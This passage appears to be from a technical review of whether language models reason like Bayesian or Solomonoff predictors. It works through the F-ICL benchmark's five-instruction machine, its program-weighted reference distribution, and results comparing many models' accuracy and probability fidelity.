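Whether the prior is stated makes the biggest difference to how an error should be interpreted. A model whose answers differ from the coin reference may have started with a different prior about coins. ProteinWorld states the prior, which rules out that explanation, so the errors models make there without reasoning are the clearest evidence of poor updating in the three studies. But the calculation is also much harder. The coin problem requires little more than a count, while ProteinWorld requires several probability densities, which a model without reasoning has to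 compute before it writes anything.

Reasoning also helped with coins. Li and colleagues found that three of their open models, when they reasoned before answering, wrote down the old and new counts and answered from the total. They then counted the 64 flips as between 58 and 67 flips, whether they had seen the list or the totals. Among more recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both forms as worth about 64 flips, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. The failures of small models that answer immediately are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do when they reason.

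### What a close match can show

A model may match the coin reference because it remembers the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession and appears in many textbooks. ProteinWorld's invented names prevent a model from recalling facts about the proteins, but not from recalling Bayes' rule or the formula for a normal distribution. Applying a familiar formula correctly to new numbers is useful, but it differs from inferring a rule from examples because the researchers have already supplied the possible explanations and the probability of the data under each.

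As with the bijection task, a match doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. They distinguished between the model's beliefs about the user, the probabilities it gives to each flight, and its final recommendation. Many beliefs can lead to the same recommendation. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to copy a Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on users' actual choices.

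Tsvilodub and colleagues could partly recover beliefs about the user from the internal activity of both versions. When they altered those beliefs in the first version, its recommendations changed to some extent, which is evidence that it used the beliefs. But more accurate recovered beliefs were not associated with flight probabilities closer to the assistant's. The researchers could not have found either result from the recommendations alone.

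The coin reference also includes very few hypotheses. It assumes that each flip is independent, so only the number of heads matters. After ten flips that alternate perfectly, starting with heads, it gives a probability of 6/12, or 50%, for heads on the next flip. A reasoner who also considers the rule "heads and tails alternate", with a prior of only 1%, would give 98%. The exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 2,772 under the uniform coin prior but is certain under the alternating rule, so the rule's posterior is about 97%. Measured against the coin reference, the 98% answer would be a large error.

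*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of two symbols that followed simple repeating rules. The model continued short sequences with random-looking output, but with longer ones it switched sharply to following the rule perfectly, even when the prompt described the source as a weighted coin. Judging whether such a switch comes at the right moment requires a reference distribution that includes rules as well as coins and gives each a prior.

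## A reference distribution built from every short program

A reference distribution that covers both coin flips and repeating patterns needs a single way to describe them, and computer programs provide one. A program that prints alternating heads and tails is very short, while a program that prints a patternless list of flips has to contain the whole list. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a prior that treats every possible program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Researchers now call prediction with this prior Solomonoff induction.

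### Weighting programs by length

A program is a string of bits, and a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.

The weight of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

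M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x.

The prediction is a ratio of two such sums:

P(next symbol | x) = M(x followed by that symbol) / M(x).

This is the same calculation as in the 2, 4, 8 example, but the hypotheses are programs. The programs' lengths determine how plausible doubling is compared with the circle formula, so nobody has to judge that. The lengths do depend on the programming language, however. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review in the journal *Entropy*, relates the method to Occam's razor and to Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

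*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that this framework is the right formal account of inductive reasoning. Much of its appeal comes from a guarantee described in *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024). If the shortest program for a sequence has N bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most about N, however long the sequence is.

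When an N-bit program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the predictor makes at most N errors. The programs' weights start with a total of at most one. When the predictor's top choice is wrong, the programs that predicted the correct symbol held no more than half of the remaining weight, so each error removes at least half. After k errors, at most 2^(−k) is left. The true program is never removed, and its weight is 2^(−N), so k can't exceed N. With a 30-bit program, the predictor would make at most 30 errors in a billion symbols. But that limit guarantees nothing for a sequence of only ten symbols, and the examples in a prompt are often that short.

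### Why nobody can compute the full version

Grau-Moya and colleagues list three infinities as obstacles: there are infinitely many programs, a program may run forever, and an output may have no end. The second is the most serious because a program that has printed nothing after a million steps may still print the right sequence later, and no procedure can always tell whether it will.

We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever its output begins with x. This estimate never decreases. But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall, and there is no general way to know how close the prediction is to its final value.

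Limits on program length, running time and output length make the calculation finite. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the limited version approaches the full one as the limits grow. At any fixed limits, the limited version is still a Bayesian predictor, but its prior covers only the programs within those limits.

### The claim that language models approximate it

Some researchers believe that language models already come close to Solomonoff induction. The *Entropy* review builds on the small-model experiments' result that the best predictor for a mixture of tasks is the posterior predictive over those tasks. If the tasks were the outputs of random programs, that predictor would be Solomonoff's. Web text includes code, mathematics and many other kinds of structure, although it is not the output of random programs. The review therefore describes pretraining as training on a "highly biased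 but approximately universal distribution".

The review's evidence includes compression tests by Delétang and colleagues. A predictor that gives a text probability P can compress it to about −log₂ P bits, so good prediction and good compression are equivalent. In the tests, the language model Chinchilla 70B compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Chinchilla had trained only on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in the images and sounds from the data it was compressing.

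These figures leave out the size of the model. When the researchers counted its parameters as part of the compressed file, models with billions of parameters did worse than standard compressors on one gigabyte of data. Which comparison matters depends on whether the parameters count as part of the program or as information available beforehand. A predictor can also beat PNG and still be far from the best possible, so good compression does not show that it matches Solomonoff induction.

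In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) offer a proof that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. They turn the model into a family of programs, each containing a compressed copy of a text x and a random seed for continuing it. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed copy. The total weight of these programs, M̄(x), can't exceed M(x), because Solomonoff's sum includes them along with all the others. Lower training loss shortens the programs and so raises M̄(x) towards M(x), which is why they say training approximates the prior. They base the claim about next-token prediction on a further result, that predictions from M̄ are approximately proportional to the model's own next-token probabilities.

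The last step would work for almost any predictor. A program that only counts letter frequencies can also compress text, and the same algebra would make M̄ reproduce its predictions. The conclusion therefore depends on how close M̄ is to M, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. The proof also builds the model's parameters into the universal machine, the computer that runs the programs, so that they add nothing to a program's length.

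The review accepts that a gap will remain between real models and Solomonoff's predictor, M, because real models have a limited context and no collection of text covers the outputs of all programs. It splits a model's loss into the randomness of the data, the extra loss that M would have, and the model's distance from M. Nobody can measure this distance for a deployed model, because that would require computing M.

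### A machine with five instructions

Ozelim and Zenil made the distance measurable by choosing a machine so small that a computer can run every short program on it. Their machine, F, is a close relative of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. It has a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its five instructions are:

| Instruction | Effect |
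|---|---|
| `<` | Move the head one cell to the left |
| `>` | Move the head one cell to the right |
| `+` | Flip the bit under the head |
| `[` | If the bit under the head is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the bit under the head is 1, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

The two brackets form a loop that repeats as long as the bit under the head is 1 when the program reaches the closing bracket. A program is valid if its brackets match.

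Every cell starts at 0. The input then goes onto the tape from the centre rightwards, and the head starts on the input's first bit. The program halts after its last instruction. The output is the final bits in all the cells the head visited, including the starting cell, read from left to right.

The program `[+>]+` shows how much five instructions can do. With the input 110, it runs as follows:

| Step | Instruction | What happens | First three cells |
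|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | The bit is 1, so the program enters the loop | 110 |
| 2 | `+` | The first bit becomes 0 | 010 |
| 3 | `>` | The head moves to the second cell | 010 |
| 4 | `]` | The bit is 1, so the loop repeats | 010 |
| 5 | `+` | The second bit becomes 0 | 000 |
| 6 | `>` | The head moves to the third cell | 000 |
| 7 | `]` | The bit is 0, so the loop ends | 000 |
| 8 | `+` | The third bit becomes 1 | 001 |

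In binary with the lowest digit first, 110 is three and 001 is four, so this program has added one. It adds one to other numbers too, although the output leaves out any digits the head didn't visit.

With an unlimited tape and unlimited time, F could carry out any computation. Ozelim and Zenil limit it to programs of 13 instructions, runs of 1,024 steps and a tape of 128 cells. They count a program as never halting if it uses up its steps, or if the whole machine returns to an earlier state and so would loop forever. Within these limits F can count, do simple arithmetic and perform limited recursion, but the reference distribution covers a much narrower range of rules than Solomonoff's theory.

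### Weighting 86 million programs

Five symbols can form about 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, but only 86,211,883 have matching brackets. Ozelim and Zenil ran all of those on a single laptop graphics card.

To set the weights, they needed the length of each program in bits. A program's code uses six symbols, the five instructions and a mark for the end, and a choice among six symbols takes log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. A program of L instructions has L + 1 symbols, so its code length is

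ℓ(L) = ⌈(L + 1) × log₂ 6⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For one instruction this gives 5.17 bits, rounded up to 6, and a weight of 2^(−6), or 1/64.

| Instructions | Valid programs | Code length | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 32.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 8 bits | 1/256 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 36 | 11 bits | 1/2,048 | 12.1% |
| 4 to 12 | 19,181,049 | 13 to 34 bits | 1/8,192 or less | 28.6% |
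| 13 | 67,030,785 | 37 bits | 2^(−37) | 0.3% |

The 49 shortest programs hold 71% of the weight, while the 67 million longest hold about a third of one percent, so stopping at 13 instructions loses little. Ozelim and Zenil estimate that all programs with more than 13 instructions would together have 1.4% as much weight as those they included. But examples can still rule out the short programs, and then the answer depends on longer ones.

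The prediction for a new input follows from Bayes' rule. Since a program either reproduces an example or doesn't,

P(output s | examples) = (weight of the programs that fit the examples and give s for the new input) / (weight of all the programs that fit the examples).

To calculate this quickly, Ozelim and Zenil stored a list of matching programs for every combination of input and output. The programs that fit several examples are those on all the corresponding lists. The resulting probabilities are the F reference. It is the exact posterior predictive for this prior, so it is the best predictor for tasks drawn at random from the same weighted programs. Their benchmark, F-ICL, compares language models with the F reference.

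### An example worked by hand

The 49 programs of up to three instructions are few enough to check by hand. Suppose the only example is that input 0 gives output 00, and the question is what input 1 gives.

To produce 00 from 0, a program must halt after visiting exactly two cells and leave both at 0. Fourteen programs do this. The table gives their weight in units of 1/2,048, so programs of one, two and three instructions have weights of 32, 8 and 1.

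| Programs that turn 0 into 00 | Weight of each | Result for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `<` | 32 | 01 |
| `<>` | 8 | 01 |
| `<><`, `<++`, `++<`, `<[]` | 1 | 01 |
| `>` | 32 | 10 |
| `><` | 8 | 10 |
| `><>`, `>++`, `++>`, `>[]` | 1 | 10 |
| `[]<`, `[]>` | 1 | Never halts |

The programs in the first three rows visit the cell to the left of the input, so they show a 0 before the 1. Those in the next three rows visit the cell to the right and show a 0 after the 1. The last two start with an empty loop, which they skip when the first bit is 0 but can't leave when it is 1.

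The total weight is 90. The outputs 01 and 10 each have 32 + 8 + 4 = 44, and never halting has 2. The posterior predictive probability is therefore 44/90, or 48.9%, for each output and 2/90, or 2.2%, for never halting.

If the hidden program were `<`, an answer key would list only 01 and count 10 as wrong, although the example supports both equally. A model that gave 01 all the probability would get full marks, and a model that split it evenly between 01 and 10 might not. F-ICL drops the never-halting outcome from its rule-learning tasks and rescales the rest, which leaves 50% for each output here. The second model then matches the reference distribution exactly, while the first is 0.31 bits away from it by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

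The two crude predictors that illustrate pattern completion would both answer 00, the only output they have seen. None of the 14 programs gives 00 for input 1, so that prediction is a full bit away from the reference. With a limit of four instructions, copying would have some support, because the program `[+]<` turns both 0 and 1 into 00, but its weight is only a quarter of a unit. The answers people find natural can also differ from those that are simple on this machine. For example, a person might repeat the digit and answer 11, which none of the 14 programs produces.

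If a second example maps input 1 to 01, only the six programs in the first three rows remain. For every input, all six output a 0 followed by the input's first bit. We can't tell from the examples which of the six produced them, but this no longer affects any prediction.

### Predicting an output bit by bit

The same method can predict the next symbol of a single output. F-ICL uses this for its continuation tasks, which give the input and reveal the output one symbol at a time. The next symbol can be 0, 1 or the end of the output, and the reference adds up the weight of the programs that agree with what has appeared so far.

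Ozelim and Zenil give an example with the input 10 and programs of up to five instructions. Outputs that begin with 0 have a total probability of 57.6%, and the output 0 alone has 14.9%. The probability that an output ends after a first 0 is therefore 0.149/0.576, or 25.9%.

| Output so far | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Output ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0% |
| 0 | 32.9% | 41.2% | 25.9% |
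| 01 | 8.1% | 4.6% | 87.3% |

In the actual continuation tasks, the reference distribution favours programs that are fast as well as short. Ozelim and Zenil add the length of a code for the running time to the length of the program, so a three-instruction program that halts after four steps has a total length of 11 + 5 = 16 bits. This follows Leonid Levin's variant of Solomonoff's idea.

### Removing the preference for zeros

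Because the tape starts filled with 0s, F needs extra instructions to write a 1 outside the input. On the original machine, the probability that an output begins with 1 is only about 28%. A model that tends to answer 0 would gain from this without inferring anything.

Ozelim and Zenil correct for this by adding a mirror image of every program. The mirrored version flips every bit of the input, runs the original program and then flips every bit of the output. One extra bit at the start of the code selects the ordinary or the mirrored version. With x̄ standing for x with all its bits flipped, and with no examples given, the new probability is

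P_mirrored(s | x) = ½ P(s | x) + ½ P(s̄ | x̄).

For programs of up to five instructions, F gives the output 11 a probability of 8.9% for input 10, but it gives the flipped output, 00, a probability of 23.9% for the flipped input, 01. The mirrored machine gives both cases the average, 16.4%. The formula treats 0 and 1 alike, so the correction is exact for every input and output. The reference therefore gives no advantage to a model that prefers one symbol, and F-ICL includes the original and flipped versions of each task to detect such preferences.

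In the example with 0 and 00, the two answers remain tied after this change. A mirrored program fits if the original turns 1 into 11, and four originals do: `<+`, `>+`, `<+>` and `>+<`. Together, their mirrored versions add 9 units of weight to 01 and 9 to 10. Each output now has 53 of the 108 units, and never halting has the other 2.

### Checking the calculation

To check F for errors, Ozelim and Zenil wrote a second, simpler version in Python and compared it with the fast one. For programs of five instructions and all 511 inputs of up to eight bits, the two versions agreed on how many programs gave each output. A stricter check compared the lists of programs themselves, since two lists can have the same length but different members.

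They also reran samples of the stored programs to confirm their outputs and running times. For small programs, the stored lists gave exactly the same posterior as a direct calculation over all programs, with zero to five examples. A separate audit of the finished tasks found two errors that no measure of accuracy would have revealed. These checks are good evidence that the numbers follow from the stated machine and weights, but they don't test whether those weights are a sensible prior.

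Ozelim and Zenil also tested how much the limit of 13 instructions matters. For 120 rule-learning tasks, they calculated the reference once with programs of up to six instructions and once with the full set. The two versions differed by 0.028 bits on average and had the same top answer in 98% of cases. Nearly all of the difference came from whether slow programs were given less weight, and only 0.002 bits came from the longer programs. However, the hidden programs in these tasks had at most six instructions, so the agreement is weaker evidence about harder tasks, where the rule may need seven or more.

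### Sampling programs instead of listing them

Grau-Moya and colleagues also use a relative of Brainfuck, but they use it to train networks. They generate random programs in this seven-instruction language, run each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and train the networks to predict the outputs. As in the other experiments with small models, the training distribution supplies the prior, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce the limited form of Solomonoff induction. Sampling can include much longer programs than a complete list can, and it provides unlimited training data.

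Most random programs produce dull outputs, such as a single repeated symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that they can favour more interesting programs and still have a universal prior, provided every program keeps some chance of appearing. One simple method raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. It also changed the programs' weights in the prior. The long-run guarantee still holds, but predictions for a short sequence can change.

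Sampling doesn't give the correct probabilities, because many programs can produce the same output and an exact posterior would require finding all of them. Grau-Moya and colleagues know only the program they ran, so they remove its unnecessary instructions and use the remaining length as an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. If the shortened program is 40 bits long, M(x) is at least 2^(−40), so the ideal predictor's total log-loss is at most 40 bits. It may be much lower, because every other program that gives the same output adds to M(x).

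Every network's loss was below this limit, although none of them saw the programs that produced the outputs. That is good evidence of learning, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit "rather loose", and it doesn't show how far the networks were from the ideal predictor. They could measure that distance only for a simpler family of sequences, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones and an exact prediction method exists. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched that method on sequences of the training length, but the transformers failed on sequences four times as long.

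*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the theory, but to test how well a model compresses data. A hundred symbols that repeat "01" can be described much more briefly as "print 01 fifty times", while a patternless string has no shorter description. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, the test defines intelligence as repeatedly condensing information to reveal deeper patterns. It needs no human answers as a standard, and a short description that reproduces the data is evidence of more than copying. But no general method can compute the length of the shortest description, so SuperARC grades models against estimates of complexity. A model could also find a very short program that turns 0 into 00 and still put all its confidence in 01 as the output for the next input, when 10 is just as likely.

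## How far language models are from the program-based reference

F-ICL measures how closely a language model's probabilities match the F reference on two kinds of task. In an induction task, the prompt gives examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, and the model predicts the output for another input. Ozelim and Zenil ask each question with every number of examples from zero to eight. In a continuation task, the model sees part of an output and predicts the next symbol, which is 0, 1 or a full stop for the end. The prompts mention a fixed program but don't describe machine F or how it weights programs.

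In continuation tasks, the model's probabilities for the three symbols can be compared directly with the reference probabilities. An induction answer can be several bits long, so Ozelim and Zenil compare probabilities for at most six candidate outputs: the five with the highest reference probability and the correct one. They multiply the model's probabilities for the successive bits of each candidate, then rescale the results to sum to one.

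The induction score depends only on the 37% of cases in which the examples leave more than one candidate, because when only one remains, every predictor gives it 100% after rescaling.

### A scale with three fixed points

The F reference scores 1, the keystroke reference scores ½, and the worst possible predictor, which puts all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under the F reference, scores 0. In the keystroke reference, each keystroke is 0, 1 or "end" with equal probability, so a given output of n bits has probability (1/3)^(n+1). If the candidates in an induction task are 0 and 010, their probabilities are 1/9 and 1/81, or 90% and 10% after rescaling.

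Let D be a model's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the F reference on one kind of task, and let D_key and D_worst be the same average for the keystroke reference and the worst predictor. The score is

1 − D / (2 × D_key) if D is at most D_key, and

½ × (D_worst − D) / (D_worst − D_key) if D is larger.

The overall score is the mean of the induction and continuation scores.

The formula can be applied to a single prediction, such as the one in the earlier continuation example. With input 10 and output 01 so far, the reference gave an 87.3% probability that the output ended there.

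| Predictor | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Output ends | Divergence in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F reference | 8.1% | 4.6% | 87.3% | 0 | 1 |
| Expects the end | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| Keystroke reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.238 | 0.50 |
| Expects more bits | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.494 | 0.30 |
| Worst predictor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.864 | 0 |

The keystroke reference is much closer to the F reference than to the worst predictor, because it spreads its probability evenly and so avoids placing high probability on a wrong symbol. A model that does place high probability on one can easily fall below ½, even if its other predictions are good.

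The midpoint also doesn't represent a complete lack of information. The keystroke reference favours short outputs, as the F reference does, so in induction tasks it is slightly closer to the F reference (0.110 bits) than a uniform distribution over the candidates is (0.122 bits).

### What pattern completion costs

To check that induction tasks can expose pattern completion, Ozelim and Zenil scored two foils, the frequency-based and copying predictors described at the start. They drew the tasks at random from the program prior, so the F reference was the best possible predictor. After twelve examples, the frequency foil's average log-loss was still 2.2 bits above the reference's, and the copying foil's was about 13 bits above.

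A small case shows where the frequency foil goes wrong. Suppose input 0 gives 00, input 1 gives 01, and the task is to predict the output for an empty input. Each output appears once in the examples, so the foil gives each a probability of one half. But every program of up to three instructions that fits both examples outputs 00 for the empty input. If 00 is correct, the foil loses one bit and the F reference loses nothing.

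The copying foil does much worse because it puts nearly all its probability on one output. Ozelim and Zenil give every other output a probability of about one in a billion to avoid an infinite penalty, so the penalty for a wrong copy is about 30 bits. The foil's average penalty is 13 bits, so it was probably wrong a little over 40% of the time.

Continuation tasks are worse at exposing a superficial predictor. In a worked example, a foil that ignores the input and averages the reference's predictions over all inputs came within 0.006 bits of the reference when predicting the first symbol. Ozelim and Zenil found that a third kind of task, inferring the input from an output, separated their foils better. They did not score language models on it because current services don't readily provide a probability for each possible input.

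### Accurate answers with distant probabilities

Ozelim and Zenil assembled a panel of 105 runs in July 2026. It includes open models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters and commercial models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Some runs use the same model at different levels of compression or through different services. Of the 105 runs, 81 returned usable probabilities, covering 46 distinct models.

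With eight examples, the most accurate runs answered 92% of the induction questions correctly. They were the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Grok 4.5, and a combination of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 alone was correct on 99% of the questions it answered, but a safety filter blocked 12 of the 120. The panel averaged 62%.

Of the 46 models, 45 scored below ½ for fidelity. GPT-4o scored 0.43, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.33 even though its accuracy was 86%. The exception was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which scored 0.51 but answered only 32% of the questions correctly when run locally. Accuracy and fidelity were not significantly correlated across models.

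The F reference reached 98% accuracy with four examples and 100% with five. This is partly because Ozelim and Zenil kept only induction tasks on which the reference reaches the correct answer by the last example.

The fidelity scores also come from models that had little or no opportunity to reason. OpenAI's newer models provide token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 128 reasoning tokens. Reasoning made a large difference in ProteinWorld, so the F-ICL scores may be a poor guide to how the same models perform when they reason at length. The panel also predates models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

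### Predicting where an output ends

Each continuation prediction covers whether the output ends at that point and, if it doesn't, which bit comes next. Predicting the end symbol accounts for 89% of the models' average divergence from the F reference on continuations.

The median model gave a 44% probability that the output would end before its first bit, although this was impossible and the reference gave it 0%. Some models gave it 99%. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that chat models confuse the end of the program's output with the end of their own reply, but they didn't test this.

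The reference makes large errors about the end too. The two rows below compare its predictions with those of 24 models run through commercial services.

| Reference probability that the output ends | Models' average probability | How often the output ended |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 24% | 20% |
| Less than 10% | 43% | 0.7% |

In the first row, the models are much closer to the truth than the reference is, but their scores are lower because they differ from the reference. In the second row, the models are badly wrong.

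To remove this problem, Ozelim and Zenil rescored the predictions using only the probabilities of 0 and 1, rescaled to sum to one. On this measure, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the program-based reference than the keystroke reference was. The models' average divergence was 0.121 bits, compared with 0.057 bits for an even split between 0 and 1. A divergence of 0.057 bits is about the distance between an even split and a split of 77% to 23%. The main result therefore still holds, but the gap is much smaller, and gpt-oss-20b falls below the midpoint, like most of the other models.

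The models' ranking on the full continuation measure has a correlation of 0.97 with their ranking on predicting the end, but only 0.18 with their ranking on the bits. So a claim that one model is closer to the F reference than another is mostly a claim about how they predict the end.

The induction scores avoid this difficulty because they don't include a separate prediction of the end. They were below ½ in 80 of 81 runs, and in 76 of 81 when Ozelim and Zenil recalculated the reference with all programs of up to 13 instructions. These scores are stronger evidence of a general gap than the continuation score is.

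### Tasks that don't follow the prior

The F reference is the best predictor only for tasks drawn from its own prior, and Ozelim and Zenil didn't draw the panel's tasks that way. Random draws from the prior would have produced mostly short, simple outputs. For the continuation tasks, they instead took equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight bits and, within each length, equal numbers from three levels of complexity. This tests a wider range of cases but includes many outputs to which the reference assigns low probability.

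The choice of lengths also makes the reference wrong about where outputs end. On average, it gives a 37% probability that an output ends after one bit and 82% that it ends after two, but the shortest output in the set has three bits. A model that correctly predicted a third bit would score worse because it disagreed with the reference.

On these tasks, the F reference had an average log-loss of 2.65 bits per symbol. The keystroke reference had 1.59 bits, which is log₂ 3, the log-loss from always giving the correct symbol a probability of one third. Of the 80 runs, 39 predicted the actual symbols better than the F reference did. On the induction tasks, both references had a log-loss of 0.93 bits per symbol.

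So a score below ½ means only that the model's probabilities are further from the F reference than random typing is, not that the model predicts worse than random typing. Ozelim and Zenil adopt this weaker reading. When they reweighted the continuation tasks to undo the length quota, 77 of 80 runs still had an overall score below ½. The quota therefore doesn't explain why the models are far from the reference, but it does give reason to doubt that being closer would be better on these tasks.

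Log-loss gives a separate reason to think that many models handled the continuation tasks badly, because it uses what actually came next instead of the F reference's probabilities. The models' average log-loss was 1.86 bits per symbol higher than the keystroke reference's, or about 3.4 bits in total. Much of the loss still comes from predicting the end, so it may reflect confusion about the format as well as poor inference.

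### Size, training and release date

Larger models gave more correct answers but were not detectably closer to the F reference. Among 32 models with known sizes, the correlation with size was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.10 for fidelity. The 95% confidence interval for the fidelity correlation is −0.26 to 0.43, so fidelity could still improve moderately with size.

Several direct comparisons show the same separation between accuracy and fidelity:

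| Comparison | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters | Up 30 points | Up 0.04 |
| Ministral-3 14B, from base to instruction-tuned | About the same | 0.47 to 0.39 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92% to 86% | 0.43 to 0.33 |
| phi-4, from full precision to 2-bit | 62% to 34% | 0.38 to 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from full precision to 2-bit | 32% to 7% | 0.51 to 0.45 |

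The last two rows concern quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Heavy compression left gpt-oss-20b almost unable to answer the questions, but its fidelity score was still higher than GPT-4o's. Scoring higher than other models is therefore poor evidence that a model can learn rules from examples.

Ozelim and Zenil treat the fall in fidelity after post-training as one of their two firmest findings. Instruction tuning also lowered the score of Qwen3 30B, from 0.45 to 0.31. Further training for reasoning lowered Ministral's score to 0.36 and raised Qwen's to 0.33. Ozelim and Zenil suggest that post-training shifts a model's probabilities towards the preferred answer format and away from the algorithmic prior.

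However, they measured these changes with the full score, where a model's rank depends mostly on how well it predicts the end. Instruction tuning teaches a model when to finish a reply, so it could lower the score by changing how the model uses the full stop, without changing how it infers rules. The two base models may be closer to the reference for the same reason.

The comparison by release date has the same weakness. Among the eight OpenAI models with a fidelity score, the oldest scored highest, and the seven later ones scored between 0.27 and 0.37. Ozelim and Zenil had to use one interface for the GPT-4 generation and another for the GPT-5 generation. The decline in fidelity scores could come from that change or from the end symbol.

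Ozelim and Zenil cite SuperARC as support for the decline. On this compression test by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, new releases often did worse than older ones. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) also reports this result, in an interview with Zenil. Ozelim and Zenil are among the creators of both tests, and both tests rest on algorithmic information theory, though Ozelim and Zenil describe them as unrelated. Agreement between the two tests is therefore weaker support than a matching result from a separate group using a different method. ARC scores rose steeply over much of the same period, so any decline on these two tests doesn't extend to rule learning in general.

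### The effect of more examples

In 69 of 81 runs, the model diverged more from the F reference after one example than after none. Ozelim and Zenil call this over-commitment, because the two crude foils also put too much weight on a single example.

But after one example, the models were less certain than they should have been, which doesn't fit a simple story of overconfidence. Their probabilities over the candidates that still fitted had an average entropy of 1.46 bits, compared with 0.93 for the reference. A model's distance from the reference can also grow because the model doesn't update its probabilities. Suppose both start with equal probabilities for two candidates, and an example moves the reference to 90% and 10%. A model that stays at 50% for each is now 0.15 bits away. Some of the increase may therefore come from models that react too little to the first example.

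The gap narrowed as the models saw more examples. The average induction score was 0.414 over all cases but 0.489 over those with at least seven examples, and the number of runs scoring above ½ rose from 1 to 25. Most of these 25 runs used newer models, including Qwen3.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect the gap to narrow if the models started with a different prior and then learned from the evidence, but a model that updated poorly could also improve as the task became easier.

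The late scores are based on few cases, because usually only one candidate is left by the final example. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.43 to 0.61, so we can't tell whether the typical model ends up above or below the midpoint.

In the median run, the model also needed about two and a half times as many examples as the reference to reach a correct answer. Even with eight examples, the models gave the correct output an average probability of 58%, compared with 99.9% for the reference. Eight examples rule out almost every competing short program, so a reasoner who gives short programs substantial weight would have little reason for that much doubt.

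On continuation tasks, 67 of 80 runs were closer to the reference after six to eight bits than after two to four. The improvement was modest, and it looks larger than it is because the comparison starts at two bits, where the median divergence was highest and the reference wrongly gives an 82% probability that the output is about to end.

### Wrong answers that copy an example

Errors in the induction tasks are more direct evidence of pattern completion. In 42 runs through commercial services, 41% of wrong answers exactly copied an output from the examples. With eight examples the share reached 70%, and models were especially likely to copy the most recent output. Only 2.8% of wrong answers matched the F reference's most probable answer. The models therefore weren't failing by choosing the simplest explanation on this machine when the truth was more complicated.

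The rise from 41% to 70% overstates the change in behaviour, partly because the 41% includes cases with no examples, where a model has nothing to copy. A random wrong answer is also more likely to match an example's output when there are more examples. There are only four possible two-bit outputs, so eight examples could easily include them all. The preference for the latest output is harder to explain by chance.

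Other errors show that the models often missed basic features of the rule. In 46% of cases, the wrong answer didn't have the right number of bits. Where the reference still allowed more than one answer, 31% of the wrong answers had a reference probability of zero, meaning no program in the scored set both fitted the examples and produced that answer. A longer or slower program might have done so, and the prompt includes no limit on length or running time.

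Difficulty was more closely related to surface features than to the amount of evidence needed. Accuracy was 68% on tasks where the most common output in the examples was the correct answer, and 59% on the rest. The number of examples the reference needed, the length of the hidden program and the prior weight of the correct answer together explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty.

Copying can't account for all the correct answers, though. In six tasks, the correct output never appeared among the examples, and the models still answered 42% of these correctly. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the models are unlikely to have guessed unseen strings of bits that often. Copying also can't easily explain how the most accurate models got more than 90% of all questions right. Many models seem to infer some of the rules and give a familiar output when they can't infer the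 rule.

Different models also failed on different questions. When Ozelim and Zenil took the most common answer across the commercial services, it was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than the best single run. A vote would help little if every model followed the same misleading cue.

### Simple statistics and a missing control

Ozelim and Zenil also compared the models with two standard predictors that count symbols. The order-0 predictor counts how often each symbol has appeared, while the order-1 predictor counts what followed earlier occurrences of the latest symbol. Each adds one half to every count. With two symbols,

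P(next symbol) = (times it appeared + ½) / (total number of appearances + 1).

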